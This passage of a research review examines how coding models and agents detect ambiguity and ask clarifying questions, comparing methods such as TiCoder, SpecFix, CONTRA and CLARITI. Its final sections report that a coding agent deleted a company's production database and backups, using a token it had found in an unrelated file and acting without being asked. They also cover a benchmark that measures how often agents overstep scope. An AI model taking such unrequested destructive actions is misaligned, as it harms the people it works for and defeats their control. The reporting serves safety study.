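Finding a real difference between programs doesn't guarantee a good question either. In *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025) tested a version of ClarifyGPT that answers its own questions from the examples in the task. One task said to swap the case of all letters and replace all vowels, and most of the candidate programs swapped the case of only the consonants. Four of ClarifyGPT's five questions were unrelated to this difference, its answer to the fifth was inconclusive, and every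 program it wrote afterwards failed.

### Asking the user to judge a test

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) presents TiCoder, a tool that shows the user a test instead of a written question. A model writes candidate programs and candidate tests, and TiCoder runs each test on each program. It scores a test by dividing the size of the smaller group of programs (those that pass or those that fail) by the size of the larger group. A test that splits ten programs five to five scores 1, and one that splits them nine to one scores 0.11. TiCoder shows the highest-scoring test first because either answer will rule out many programs.

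The user replies that the test should pass, that it should fail, or that the function isn't defined for that input. TiCoder then discards the programs that contradict the reply. In a second version, the user can type the correct output. *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of a request for the elements that two lists share. A user who rejects a test whose expected output repeats an element has settled how to treat duplicates, perhaps without having thought about them before.

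TiCoder can also show a test when all the programs agree, which could reveal a misreading they all share or a specification that is clear but wrong.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers. (*Intent Formalization* calls them all professional developers, but the study lists six from industry and nine from academia.) Each person completed three tasks, using a different assistant for each. All three assistants started with the same five programs, four of which were wrong, and the person had to decide which program, if any, was correct. One assistant showed all five programs at once. The other two first asked the person about two tests and removed the programs that the answers ruled out, which normally left three or four.

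| | No tests | Judge each test | Supply each output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

The improvement in correct decisions was statistically significant only for judging tests. Mental load fell significantly with both kinds of test, but the differences in time could be due to chance.

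The researchers chose tests that would each expose one or two of the wrong programs, so TiCoder worked under favourable conditions. The participants also had clear task descriptions and could ask the interviewer for help. The study therefore shows that tests help people check code, but it is weaker evidence about ambiguous requests.

Some participants also gave wrong answers. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw a test giving 0 for the list [1, 2, 4, 6] accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. After a wrong answer, TiCoder discards every correct program, so users need a way to skip tests they are unsure about.

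A larger experiment used the correct solution to each problem, instead of a user, to judge the tests. Judging one test raised the pass@1 of one version of GPT-4 on MBPP from 67.1% to 81.6%, and judging four more raised it only to 83.7%. An earlier version of TiCoder, described in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), needed an average of 1.7 queries on MBPP to find a test that matched the user's intent. Fakhoury and colleagues call their results an upper bound because real users make mistakes.

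### Rewriting the specification without asking

Jia and colleagues argue that a model can often resolve ambiguity without asking the user, because the examples in a specification may already show the intent. Their method, SpecFix, samples 20 programs and groups them by behaviour. It chooses the largest group that passes all the examples. If no group passes, it has the model repair a program until that program passes. The model then compares the chosen program with the rejected ones and makes a small change to the specification so that it fits only the chosen behaviour.

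One task asked for a program that deletes "repeating" connections from a network. All 20 programs that DeepSeek-V3 wrote kept the first copy of each repeated connection, although the example in the task showed that every copy should be removed. ClarifyGPT would have found no disagreement among the programs and asked no questions. SpecFix detected the misreading because all 20 programs failed the example, and it added an instruction to keep only connections that appear exactly once.

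SpecFix changed about 24% of the descriptions in two sets of short problems and raised pass@1 by 4.3 percentage points on average. Most of this gain seems to come from matching the examples. For GPT-4o on one of the sets, pass@1 rose by 0.9% in relative terms when SpecFix only reduced disagreement, by 4.2% when it only matched the examples, and by 6.8% when it did both. If a specification has no examples, SpecFix rewrites it to fit the model's most common reading. That would make the programs more consistent, but if that reading is wrong, it could also write the mistake into the specification.

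Tian and Chen (2025), in *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation*, try to recover the model's interpretation from the code it wrote, or Ŝ from P in the notation of Sion and April. Their method, Specine, works as follows:

1. A model writes a program from the specification and, separately, writes tests for it.
2. If the program fails any test, the model describes what the program does, using only the code.
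3. The model compares this description with the original specification and adds clarifications of up to ten kinds, such as the purpose, the output format or an explained example.
4. The model writes a new program. Specine keeps the clarifications if the new program passes more tests, and it can repeat the process up to ten times.

On APPS, a set of competition problems, Specine raised GPT-4o mini's pass@1 from 33.7% to 56.3%. The best of ten other methods reached 49.0%.

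Specine treats a failed test as a sign of misreading, but only 60–73% of the tests its models wrote were correct, so it will sometimes start rewriting when the program is already correct. If a program fails a test because of a bug, Specine's description of the code will present the bug as an interpretation of the task. Tian and Chen examined 60 Specine failures and attributed 23 to poor tests, 25 to unsuitable clarifications and 12 to inaccurate descriptions of the code.

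In *BeSpec*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested SpecFix and Specine on newer models, again with competition problems. With GPT-5 mini, average pass@1 was 50.7% with a plain prompt, 61.8% with SpecFix and 63.4% with Specine. PairCoder, which plans and repairs code but does not change the specification, reached 64.6%, so part of the gain from SpecFix and Specine may come from making more attempts at the code rather than from understanding the request better. SpecFix also used about 226,000 tokens per problem, compared with 34,000 for Specine and 3,000 for the plain prompt.

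Their own method, BeSpec, reached 70.6%. It predicts rules that a correct program should obey, such as "the output is YES or NO", and looks for candidate programs that break them. A broken rule can mean that the specification is unclear, that the program has a bug or that the predicted rule is wrong. BeSpec tries to tell these apart and rewrites the specification only when it judges the specification unclear. The researchers checked 120 runs and found that the rewriting improved the specification in 55 and introduced an error in 12.

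In 10 of the 120 runs, all the candidate programs contained the same misreading. Each time, an example in the problem exposed it. Developers often give no example, and without one these misreadings would have been much harder to detect.

### How CONTRA tests a question

ClarifyGPT takes a set of candidate programs and looks for a question that explains their differences. CONTRA, which Fang and colleagues released in October 2026, starts with possible questions instead and checks whether the answers would change the program.

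1. **Discovery.** A model lists possible questions in rounds. In each round, it searches once with the current list in view and once with only the request, and then merges duplicates. It stops after two rounds without a new question or at a fixed limit.
2. **Answers.** For each question, the model writes two plausible answers that fit the request and differ only on that point.
3. **Relevance.** The model drops questions that don't concern the program's required behaviour.
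4. **Resolution.** The model drops questions that the request already answers. It must quote the text that supports one answer and rules out the other.
5. **Behaviour.** The model writes three programs for each answer and at least seven inputs that are valid under both. CONTRA runs all six programs on these inputs. An answer's output on an input counts only if at least two of its three programs agree. CONTRA keeps the question if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input.
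6. **Selection.** The model picks a question to put to the user, reads the reply, and decides whether any of the other questions still need asking. It can ask up to five.

For the request for "the square of A + B", the discovery step might produce the questions "Does the square apply to the whole sum or only to A?" and "Can A or B be negative?" CONTRA would discard the second at the resolution step because the request specifies that both numbers are positive integers.

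The first question is relevant, and nothing in the request answers it. CONTRA would therefore write three programs that square the sum and three that square only A. For the inputs 2 and 3, the outputs might be:

| Answer assumed | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square the whole sum | 25 | 25 | 11 | 25 |
| Square only A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The third program in the first row contains the Python error `A + B ** 2`, but the other two outvote it. CONTRA keeps the question because 25 and 7 differ. If the user replies that the square applies to the sum, no useful question remains and the model writes the final program.

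This design reduces the risk that matching samples will hide an ambiguity. If a model usually produces A² + B, its samples will usually match and ClarifyGPT will not ask a question. CONTRA requests programs for both readings, so the model's bias toward one matters much less, provided that the model generates the relevant question.

The vote also filters out many bugs. Suppose again that each program has a 10% chance of a visible bug, and that the two answers to a question should lead to the same behaviour. Bugs can make the answers look different only if at least two of the three programs for one answer are faulty, which happens at most 5.5% of the time, compared with 41% for five ordinary samples. However, CONTRA may check many questions per task, and each is another chance for an error.

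The check can also discard a good question. For example, asking which of two tied players should come first matters only if an input contains a tie, and the generated inputs may not contain one. The answer to a question can also change the output without mattering to the user, as with the order of a list of distinct words. And if a developer types "A² + B" but wants (A + B)², the text seems to settle which formula is meant, so the resolution step removes the one question that would reveal the mistake.

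### CONTRA against three other methods

Fang and colleagues compared four methods on ClarifyCodeBench, allowing each to ask up to five questions. They used the benchmark's 80 complete problems as well as its 419 underspecified ones, so needless questions about complete problems also lowered precision. Direct prompting lets the model ask a question or write code. Ask-or-Assume adds a second agent that reviews the first agent's next step and can request a question.

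| Method | F1, GPT-5 mini | F1, Grok 4.5 | F1, Gemini 3.1 Pro | F1, GPT-5.5 | Average F1 | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONTRA | 35.36% | 36.54% | 50.49% | 42.39% | 41.20% | 45.42% | 38.01% |
| Ask-or-Assume | 17.06% | 29.17% | 37.55% | 25.51% | 27.32% | 33.02% | 23.60% |
| Direct prompting | 16.86% | 23.12% | 37.12% | 24.10% | 25.30% | 41.61% | 19.28% |
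| ClarifyGPT | 19.92% | 20.90% | 17.14% | 23.53% | 20.37% | 16.59% | 28.29% |

CONTRA had the best F1 with every model, but the averages imply that it asked roughly 38 of every 100 key questions in the benchmark, along with 46 questions that matched no new key question. Direct prompting asked roughly 19 key questions and 27 others. ClarifyGPT asked roughly 28 key questions and 142 others, so a developer would have had to answer about six questions to supply each missing detail. Some of the unmatched questions may still have been sensible.

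Direct prompting with GPT-5.5 had 59% precision and only 15% recall. CONTRA raised recall to 37% but lowered precision to 50%. The model could therefore recognise many more gaps than it mentioned when free to start coding.

The extra questions hardly improved the code. GPT-5.5 solved 64.6% of the underspecified tasks with CONTRA and 62.5% with direct prompting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 57.3% and 56.1%. The larger difference is fewer than ten of the 419 tasks. The models may often have guessed the missing details correctly, or remembered them from the public problems. In other tasks, a single unanswered question or a difficult algorithm may have made the program fail.

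Fang and colleagues also removed one step at a time, using only GPT-5 mini:

| Version | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 35.36% | 36.20% | 34.56% |
| Without the relevance check | 32.54% | 31.27% | 33.91% |
| Without the resolution check | 29.13% | 26.46% | 32.40% |
| Without running programs | 32.58% | 28.04% | 38.88% |
| Without selection based on replies | 26.69% | 20.96% | 36.72% |

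Running the programs added less than three points to F1. It raised precision by 8 points but lowered recall by 4, because it also removed some key questions. Even without this step, CONTRA's F1 was far above the 19.92% that ClarifyGPT reached with the same model. Most of CONTRA's advantage on this model therefore comes from listing many questions, checking them against the request and reconsidering them after each reply, all of which a harness could do without running any code.

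A variant, CONTRA-Flash, selects a question first and checks only that one, which reduced the number of checks by 66–96%. F1 changed by at most 1.8 points for three of the models, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell from 50.5% to 35.7%, slightly below direct prompting.

### Comparison with Claude Code and OpenHands

Fang and colleagues also ran CONTRA, Claude Code and OpenHands with the same smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B. They calculated the false positive rate on the 80 complete problems.

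| | F1 | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONTRA | 19.86% | 19.05% | 20.73% | 5.0% |
| OpenHands | 10.61% | 14.34% | 8.42% | 32.5% |
| Claude Code | 9.63% | 20.86% | 6.26% | 5.0% |

CONTRA found more than three times as many key questions as Claude Code, without asking questions about more of the complete problems. But CONTRA's F1 in this comparison was less than half its average with the four larger models, so it depends heavily on the model's ability to generate good questions. The comparison provides little evidence about how Claude Code performs with Anthropic's models. The two harnesses also had no project to explore.

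### Code that can't be run in isolation

All these tests use small programs that take an input and return or print a result. Mu and colleagues warn that ClarifyGPT doesn't suit code that takes images or files as input, and may struggle with code that returns no value, such as a program that trains a neural network. A function in a real project may read a database, call an online service or send an email. To compare six versions of such a function fairly, a test harness would have to give each one the same starting data and keep it from affecting the others or the outside world.

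The outputs may also be hard to compare. Two correct programs can produce different outputs because one records the time a second later. Almost any two versions of a web page will have different code, and the difference between page buttons and infinite scrolling appears only when someone uses the page. Detecting that difference requires a browser test written for that choice, and nobody can write the test without having already thought of the choice.

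Writing six versions of a repository change is also much more expensive than writing six short functions. In a demonstration by Fang and colleagues, Claude Code took 40 seconds and $0.47 to make one small change. At that rate, ten questions with six versions each would cost about $28 and take 40 minutes if Claude Code wrote the versions one after another.

The demonstration used a plugin that adapts CONTRA for Claude Code and reviews the agent's choices after the agent has written the code. One process extracts the choices from the agent's final report, and another looks for choices in the request and the changed code without reading the report. For an unresolved choice, the plugin writes one alternative version and a test that should distinguish it from the agent's version, then runs the test in separate copies of the repository. In the demonstration, the review took 90 seconds and cost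 $0.17, and the check that followed took 15 seconds and cost $0.06.

In the demonstration, the developer asked the agent to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to a Python library. The agent's code made the library announce support for every format an underlying package could handle, including zstd. The plugin flagged that the developer might have wanted only Brotli, and its test confirmed that the agent's version and a Brotli-only version behaved differently.

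Another choice in the same change was harder to test. Brotli support needed version 1.25 or later of the underlying package, but the library still accepted version 1.21.1. The plugin's review reported this mismatch, but comparing programs in a single environment with the newer version would have missed it, because the behaviour changes only when the older version is installed.

Fang and colleagues tried the plugin on 40 changes to single functions in six Python projects. It reported 262 choices, 116 of which (44%) came only from the independent review. Claude Code's final reply explained the gap, the decision and an alternative for 46.3% of choices, up from 2.9%. But the researchers didn't measure how many of the choices were misreadings, or whether developers found the reports useful. The plugin reported between six and seven choices per task on average, although half of the tasks were fully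 specified. Its executable checks work only with Python and the testing tool pytest. For other languages, it only lists the choices, and the developer has to judge from the description whether they matter.

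## Tests of methods that let a model decide when to ask

Comparing candidate programs takes a lot of computation in a real repository. Another approach uses less by relying on the model's own judgement of whether it has enough information, and improving that judgement through instructions, a second agent or training.

### Asking a model to rate its doubt

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), a prompt tells the model to rate its uncertainty about the request separately from its confidence in its next action. A request score of 0 means there is exactly one correct solution, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference about a choice the request leaves open, and 1 means critical details are missing. If the score reaches a set threshold, the model must ask for clarification.

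Hou and colleagues drew a similar distinction by measuring how much a model's outputs varied, whereas here the model states its doubt as a score. The prompt also tells the model to consider whether a real user would accept any valid option. That should stop it from asking about the order of a list of distinct words when the user doesn't care. But the prompt is for simulated household tasks, not code, and a model that is confident in a wrong reading will give a low doubt score.

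### Question tools and planning modes

Claude Code, Codex and Google's Antigravity all give the model a tool for asking the user questions (AskUserQuestion in Claude Code). Claude Code and Codex also have planning modes. According to the blog post *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), the agent in Codex's planning mode gathers context, identifies ambiguities and proposes a plan before it writes any code. Showing the developer a plan can expose a misreading even when the agent detects no ambiguity.

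*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested these products on tasks from HiL-Bench, each of which has several planted blockers. With default settings, the agents rarely used their question tools. Some harnesses strongly discourage or prevent questions once the agent moves from planning to implementation. Codex with GPT-5.5 had a pass@3 of 7%, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 had 3%. In SWE-agent, the harness used for the original benchmark, GPT-5.5 solved 29%, though possibly on a different selection of tasks. SWE-agent's prompt tells the model that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it can't resolve from its environment.

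The researchers then gave the agents an extra question tool and detailed guidance on asking. With the best instructions for each product, pass@3 rose to 53% for Codex and 15% for Claude Code. Codex responded most to being told that it must ask and would fail the task otherwise, and its average number of questions per attempt rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code responded more when the guidance no longer let it stay silent if it thought the code held the answer. The new version said that even implicit answers in the code weren't good enough.

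These instructions suit HiL-Bench better than they would suit an ordinary project. The benchmark's annotators made sure that the answer to a blocker was never in the project, so an agent loses nothing by refusing to infer it. In an ordinary project, an agent following the same rule would ask about conventions it could have learned by reading other files.

Simple automatic checks can be even less selective. The blog post suggests a script that searches a project for class names containing words such as "service" or "controller" and warns if more than three contain the same word. The script never checks whether the request uses that word, so in many web projects it would warn on every task.

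### A second agent that looks for gaps

An agent that is writing code may not stop to question the task. Edwards and Schuster (2026) therefore split the work between two agents in *Ask or Assume?*. The main agent explores the repository and edits the code, while an intent agent reads the record of the main agent's actions and looks for missing information. Edwards and Schuster tested this setup in the OpenHands harness on an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified.

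The abstract reports a success rate of 69.40% for two agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 61.20% for one agent that decides when to ask. The other figures in the table come from the paper's June revision, as reported in the blog post.

| Setup | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened issue, no questions | 54.80% | not given |
| Shortened issue, one agent | 61.20% | 61.60% |
| Shortened issue, two agents | 69.40% | 69.40% |
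| Full issue | 70.40% | 72.80% |

With Claude, the single agent recovered about 41% of the performance lost to shortened issues, and the pair recovered about 94%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 500 tasks, in which case the pair would have solved only five fewer than an agent given the full issues.

Timing may explain part of the difference. Claude working alone asked 43.9% of its questions late in the task, when changing course means redoing work. With two agents, 41.8% of the questions came early and 43.4% in the middle. In another setup, 97.6% came early. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 found far fewer blockers when it could read only the request, which is a reason to prefer asking in the middle of the task.

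The pair using Claude asked questions on 68.8% of the tasks. The blog post concludes that it correctly identified when it didn't need to ask, because it solved 76.92% of the remaining tasks, almost the same as the 77.56% solved by the agent that asked no questions. On a set of 500, that is 120 tasks against 121. But the two systems had the same information on those tasks, so similar results are expected. To show that the pair was right not to ask, its success rate would have to be compared with the rate on the same tasks with the full issues.

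There is better evidence that the pair asked mostly on tasks where the missing details mattered. It asked on about 344 tasks and solved about 227 of them, while the agent that asked no questions solved about 153 of the same tasks.

Kimi K2.6 reached the same overall score less efficiently. It asked on 87% of tasks and averaged 8.71 questions, while Claude averaged 3.06 on the tasks where it asked any. All the issues lacked information, so these results don't show how often either model would interrupt a developer whose request was complete.

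The method helped much less on the short puzzles of ClarifyCodeBench, where its F1 was only slightly higher than direct prompting's and well below CONTRA's. According to the CONTRA paper, the method relies on the model to decide whether to ask and often misses necessary questions. The second agent also has little to read besides the request, because the puzzles have no repository to explore.

### Training on examples of unclear requests

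A model can also learn to ask by imitating examples. In *Curiosity by Design*, Darji and Lutellier (2025) trained two small models for this. One is a classifier that rates the clarity of a request on a four-point scale. If the request is unclear, the other model writes clarifying questions. The classifier then rereads the request with the user's reply, and the cycle repeats until the request is clear enough or the cycle reaches a limit. An ordinary coding model then writes the answer.

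GPT-4o mini generated all the training data, which consisted of 4,161 requests with clarity ratings and 9,969 requests paired with clarifying questions. The model that writes the questions started as Gemma 3 1B, which has about a billion parameters.

In one example, a developer submits a JavaScript function containing only the comment "TODO: fetch user data from API" and a line that returns the data. The untrained Gemma explained the function instead of completing it. The trained version asked which fields to return and what to do if the request failed. The developer answered only the first question, the classifier accepted the result, and the coding model wrote a function that fetches data from `api.example.com`, a placeholder address. The function can't work without the real address, which the system never asked for.

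Undergraduate research assistants with two to four years of coding experience compared the trained and untrained models' questions on 100 vague requests. They preferred the trained model's questions in 68% of cases for precision and focus, 53% for ease of use in rewriting the request, and 45% for fit with the original task. For fit, they rated the trained model's questions equal or better in 87% of cases. When people compared final answers, they preferred the new system's in 82% of cases for precision and 78% for fit.

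These ratings show that training improved a very small model, but they don't measure whether the code worked. GPT-4o mini wrote the test requests from the same template as the training data, and the researchers kept only the vague ones. A classifier trained this way may do worse on the abrupt messages in real sessions, such as "Nope, still gray."

ClarifyCoder (2025) also uses synthetic examples. It adds versions that need clarification to existing programming datasets, then trains models to ask before coding when the requirements are incomplete or ambiguous. It also tests combining this with ordinary training on code, which is sensible because a model trained only on unclear requests could learn to question everything. The paper reports that models became much better at seeking clarification without losing coding ability.

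### Rewarding questions that users can answer

A model trained by imitation learns what questions look like, but not which ones help. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) first measured which kinds of missing information hurt an agent's performance most. They used GPT-5 to rewrite issues from SWE-bench Verified, removing one to three of six kinds of information from each. An agent attempted 700 of the rewritten issues and solved 23.7%, compared with 43.8% when it had the full issues.

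The researchers estimated the importance of each kind of information with Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among factors that act together. Error information, such as the list of function calls that led to a crash, scored highest at 0.183, followed by implementation details at 0.098 and expected behaviour at 0.057. The margins of error overlap, so this order is tentative.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, in two stages. It first imitated 3,000 sets of questions about issues from other repositories. In the second stage, it practised on 1,000 more issues with reinforcement learning, and a judge model scored each set of questions on four measures:

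1. **Non-redundancy:** the share of questions that the shortened issue doesn't already answer.
2. **Diversity:** the share that aren't close copies of each other or of questions about other issues.
3. **Answerability:** the share that the full issue answers, as a stand-in for what the user knows.
4. **Relevance:** the average importance of the information requested, with a weight of 0.340 for error information and 0.105 for expected behaviour.

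The reward is the average of the four scores, but a set of questions that fails any stage gets no reward. The redundancy check comes first because a question that the issue already answers would otherwise score well on answerability.

In the test, CLARITI questioned a simulated user before a separate agent began work on the code. The researchers compared CLARITI with two versions of GPT-5 on 250 shortened issues.

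| Who asked | Issues solved | Questions per issue | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
| Nobody, but with the full issue | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI leads GPT-5 by only three issues, so its main advantage is that it asked 41% fewer questions. For each issue, a developer would still get roughly one answerable question and two that were redundant or beyond their knowledge.

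Imitation alone raised the success rate only to 24.2%. A version trained without the answerability score reached 24.4%, and the researchers conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by cluttering its prompt. The other results don't fit this explanation well. About the same share of questions was answerable for that version (34.1%) as for GPT-5 nano (33.9%), yet GPT-5 nano's questions raised the success rate to 29.6%.

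The training did change what the model asked users for. In one example, a documentation tool was adding unwanted spaces to a PDF. GPT-5 asked the user to work out whether the spaces were explicit characters or came from the typesetting program, which few users could do. CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, a short example that reproduced the problem, and the software versions.

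The relevance weights have both benefits and drawbacks for detecting misreadings. A crash report helps an agent find a bug but often doesn't show what the developer wants instead. CLARITI asked about expected behaviour roughly once for every two issues, and GPT-5 did so roughly once per issue. The categories overlap, though, because a screenshot of the correct output counts as error information but also shows the intended result.

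The researchers justify the weights partly by arguing that the most commonly missing information isn't the most useful. They write that expected behaviour is missing from 65% of underspecified issues and error information from 33%, but their table has these figures swapped. If the table is right, the most common gap is also the most damaging, and this argument fails.

### Rewarding an agent for finding blockers

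CLARITI asks all its questions before the work starts, but Trinh and colleagues used HiL-Bench to train Qwen3 32B to ask during the work. The agent earned 0.3 points for each question that matched a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it also earned points equal to the fraction of all blockers it had found. For example, an agent that asked five questions and found three of four blockers earned 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.75 = 1.45 points.

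This reward encourages fairly speculative questions. In a task with four blockers, a useful question adds 0.55 points in total, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a new blocker is above about 15%. The final reward also has a condition that sets it to zero if the agent finds no blockers. Trinh and colleagues say this prevents an agent from avoiding questions altogether, but it has no effect because the fraction found is already zero in that case. An agent that never asks gets zero, which is better than what it would get by asking only bad questions.

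The researchers trained one version of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 programming tasks, then tested both on 30 unseen tasks of each kind. Precision, recall and pass@3 all improved on the kind of task used in training. Training on database tasks also improved the F1 for questions on programming tasks, and training on programming tasks improved it on database tasks, though by less. With 30 test tasks, one task changes pass@3 by more than 3 percentage points, so the size of any gain is uncertain.

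Pass@3 improved even though nothing in the reward depends on the finished code. The agent solved more tasks because it learned to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues take the transfer as evidence that the agent learned a general skill of recognising uncertainty it can't resolve alone. It may also have learned what planted blockers tend to look like, since both sets of tasks followed the same annotation rules and used the same question tool. A test on gaps that nobody had planted would help separate the two explanations.

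### Learning a user's preferences across sessions

*Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (Xu and colleagues, July 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests how coding assistants adapt to one person's ambiguous requests across sessions. Suppose a developer who asks for orders "sorted by date" always means newest first. An assistant that remembers this can write the right code without asking, while one that forgets must either risk guessing wrong or repeat a question the developer may not want to answer again. Asking fewer questions can therefore go with better code, whereas in most of the earlier experiments the models needed to ask more.

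Memory can also cause misreadings. The same developer may want the oldest orders first in a report for an accountant. A commenter on the paper's Hugging Face page asks for a way to forget or reorder preferences, so that the assistant doesn't "keep applying last month's preferences to this week's problems".

The earlier rule for when to ask shows roughly how reliable a remembered preference must be. At the 5% break-even risk in that example, a preference that held in nine of the last ten sessions wouldn't be reliable enough to use without asking. The assistant could instead mention the assumption in its plan, where the developer can check it in a few seconds.

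A stored preference also makes it harder to notice that a request is missing information, because the request then seems complete. If the harness loads preferences into the prompt as standing instructions, an outdated preference may mislead the agent just as an outdated line in CLAUDE.md does.

### Gaps that the model doesn't see

The main objection to all these methods is that a model can't ask about a gap it hasn't noticed. HiL-Bench provides some support for this. The judge attributed 76% of GPT-5.4's reasoning failures on database tasks to false beliefs when the model had no way to ask, and 84% when it could. The question tool was of little use to a model that thought it already knew the answer. *Confident and Wrong* (2026), a study of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks in one simple harness, also describes failures of interpretation that prompting couldn't fix. It proposes having agents debate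 each other or verify their own work, but leaves testing this to future research.

Even after training, models can miss gaps in a specification. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that CLARITI could spot obvious omissions but was worse than GPT-5 at noticing gaps that require a deep understanding of the code. Reinforcement learning is also limited to rewarding questions that the model asks at least occasionally during practice, so a model that never asks about ties never learns that asking about them is useful. Written examples can supply the missing question, but only if their writer has thought of it.

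But models can find many of the gaps they otherwise miss. The instructions that raised Codex from 7% to 53% did not include where the blockers were, so GPT-5.5 could find many of them once it was given a strong reason to look. CONTRA also more than doubled the same model's recall by having it list possible questions before it wrote any code.

Newer models also do much better. On 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Trinh and colleagues' HiL-Bench leaderboard with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3. Nearly all the scores correspond to a whole number of tasks out of about 300, so they are almost certainly pass@3. An agent that noticed each of four blockers independently would need a recall of about 80% to reach the top score, even if it made no other mistakes.

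Some of the rise may have other causes. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 on the leaderboard but scored 24 in the original paper, which suggests that the test conditions changed, although GPT-5.4's score barely moved. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so newer models may have seen them in training. Progress has also been uneven, with GPT-5.6 Sol scoring 32.3, lower than the older GPT-5.5 at 39.7.

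## Experiments with vague operational commands

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations. In most of the experiments so far, a misreading produces a wrong program, which a developer can still reject, but an agent with access to live systems can cause harm before anyone sees the mistake. Lasting damage is rare in the session records, so researchers study it with staged tasks.

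### What happened at PocketOS

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. When it ran into mismatched credentials, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It sent a single command, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the production data, and deleting it also deleted the backups.

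In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab also writes that the agent "wasn't told to delete a database" and acted on its own interpretation of the task. Railway recovered all the data within days. It now waits 48 hours before carrying out deletions sent by this route, so that customers can undo them.

Crane's post doesn't quote the original request, so its wording is less clear. The benchmark paper described below blames an instruction that failed to enforce its limits. Crane blames the agent for breaking explicit safety rules, although the rule the agent quoted was about destructive Git commands. Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token had full access, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but Railway didn't make the choice obvious.

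When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and added, "you never asked me to delete anything". This explanation fits the facts, but Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such a confession is generated text and doesn't show real understanding. If the explanation is right, the agent went beyond the request and was wrong about what the volume contained.

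### One task in 32 wordings

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents UnderSpecBench, which tests how agents respond to vague operational commands. It has 69 task families, such as deleting a stale branch, restarting a server or silencing an alert. The researchers based each on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool.

Each family has one environment and one correct action. Only the instruction changes, in three respects:

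- **Action:** four levels, from an explicit operation to a vague request with hints of a production system.
- **Target:** four levels, from a unique name to a phrase that fits several objects.
- **Reach of the damage:** two levels, from a contained system to a shared or production one.

That gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 instructions per family and 2,208 in total. The researchers wrote the most explicit instruction in each family by hand and produced the other 31 by substituting phrases.

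Suppose a developer wants to delete the Git branch `login-old` from a project that also contains `main`, `login-v1` and `payments-old`. The table shows how the target could become less certain. The wording is invented, except for "the old one", which is an example from the paper.

| Instruction | What it could refer to |
|---|---|
| Delete the branch `login-old` | `login-old` |
| Delete the old login branch | `login-old` or `login-v1` |
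| Delete the old branch | `login-old`, `login-v1` or `payments-old` |
| Delete the old one | Any of those three, or something that isn't a branch |

The instruction could instead keep the name but make the action vague, as in "sort out `login-old`". To extend the action's reach, the repository could be described as the one every team releases its software from.

### Scoring what changed

UnderSpecBench uses a program instead of a judge model to decide whether an action was right. For each task, the researchers list the objects the agent should change and those it must leave alone. The program then compares the state of the environment before and after the run, using file changes, command logs and the effects on any services.

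If only `login-old` is gone, the run is a safe success. If `payments-old` is gone, the agent acted on a wrong target. An agent can also exceed the scope, for example by using a more destructive command than the task requires, even on the right branch. A run with either error counts as an overstep.

If the agent changes nothing, a judge model reads its final message and decides whether the agent asked a question, refused or deferred, meaning that it stopped after something like an analysis, a plan or a trial run. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 85 of 100 such messages and found seven unclear.

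### How often agents overstepped

The agent crossed at least one boundary in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which it acted, or 27.0–46.3% of all runs. The paper's abstract gives the first range as a share of runs without restricting it to those in which the agent acted, but the introduction states this restriction and the detailed results confirm it.

| Agent and model | Acted | Overstepped (all runs) | Overstepped (runs with an action) | Asked | Refused | Deferred |
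|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% | 2.2% | 10.4% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% | 2.5% | 25.7% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
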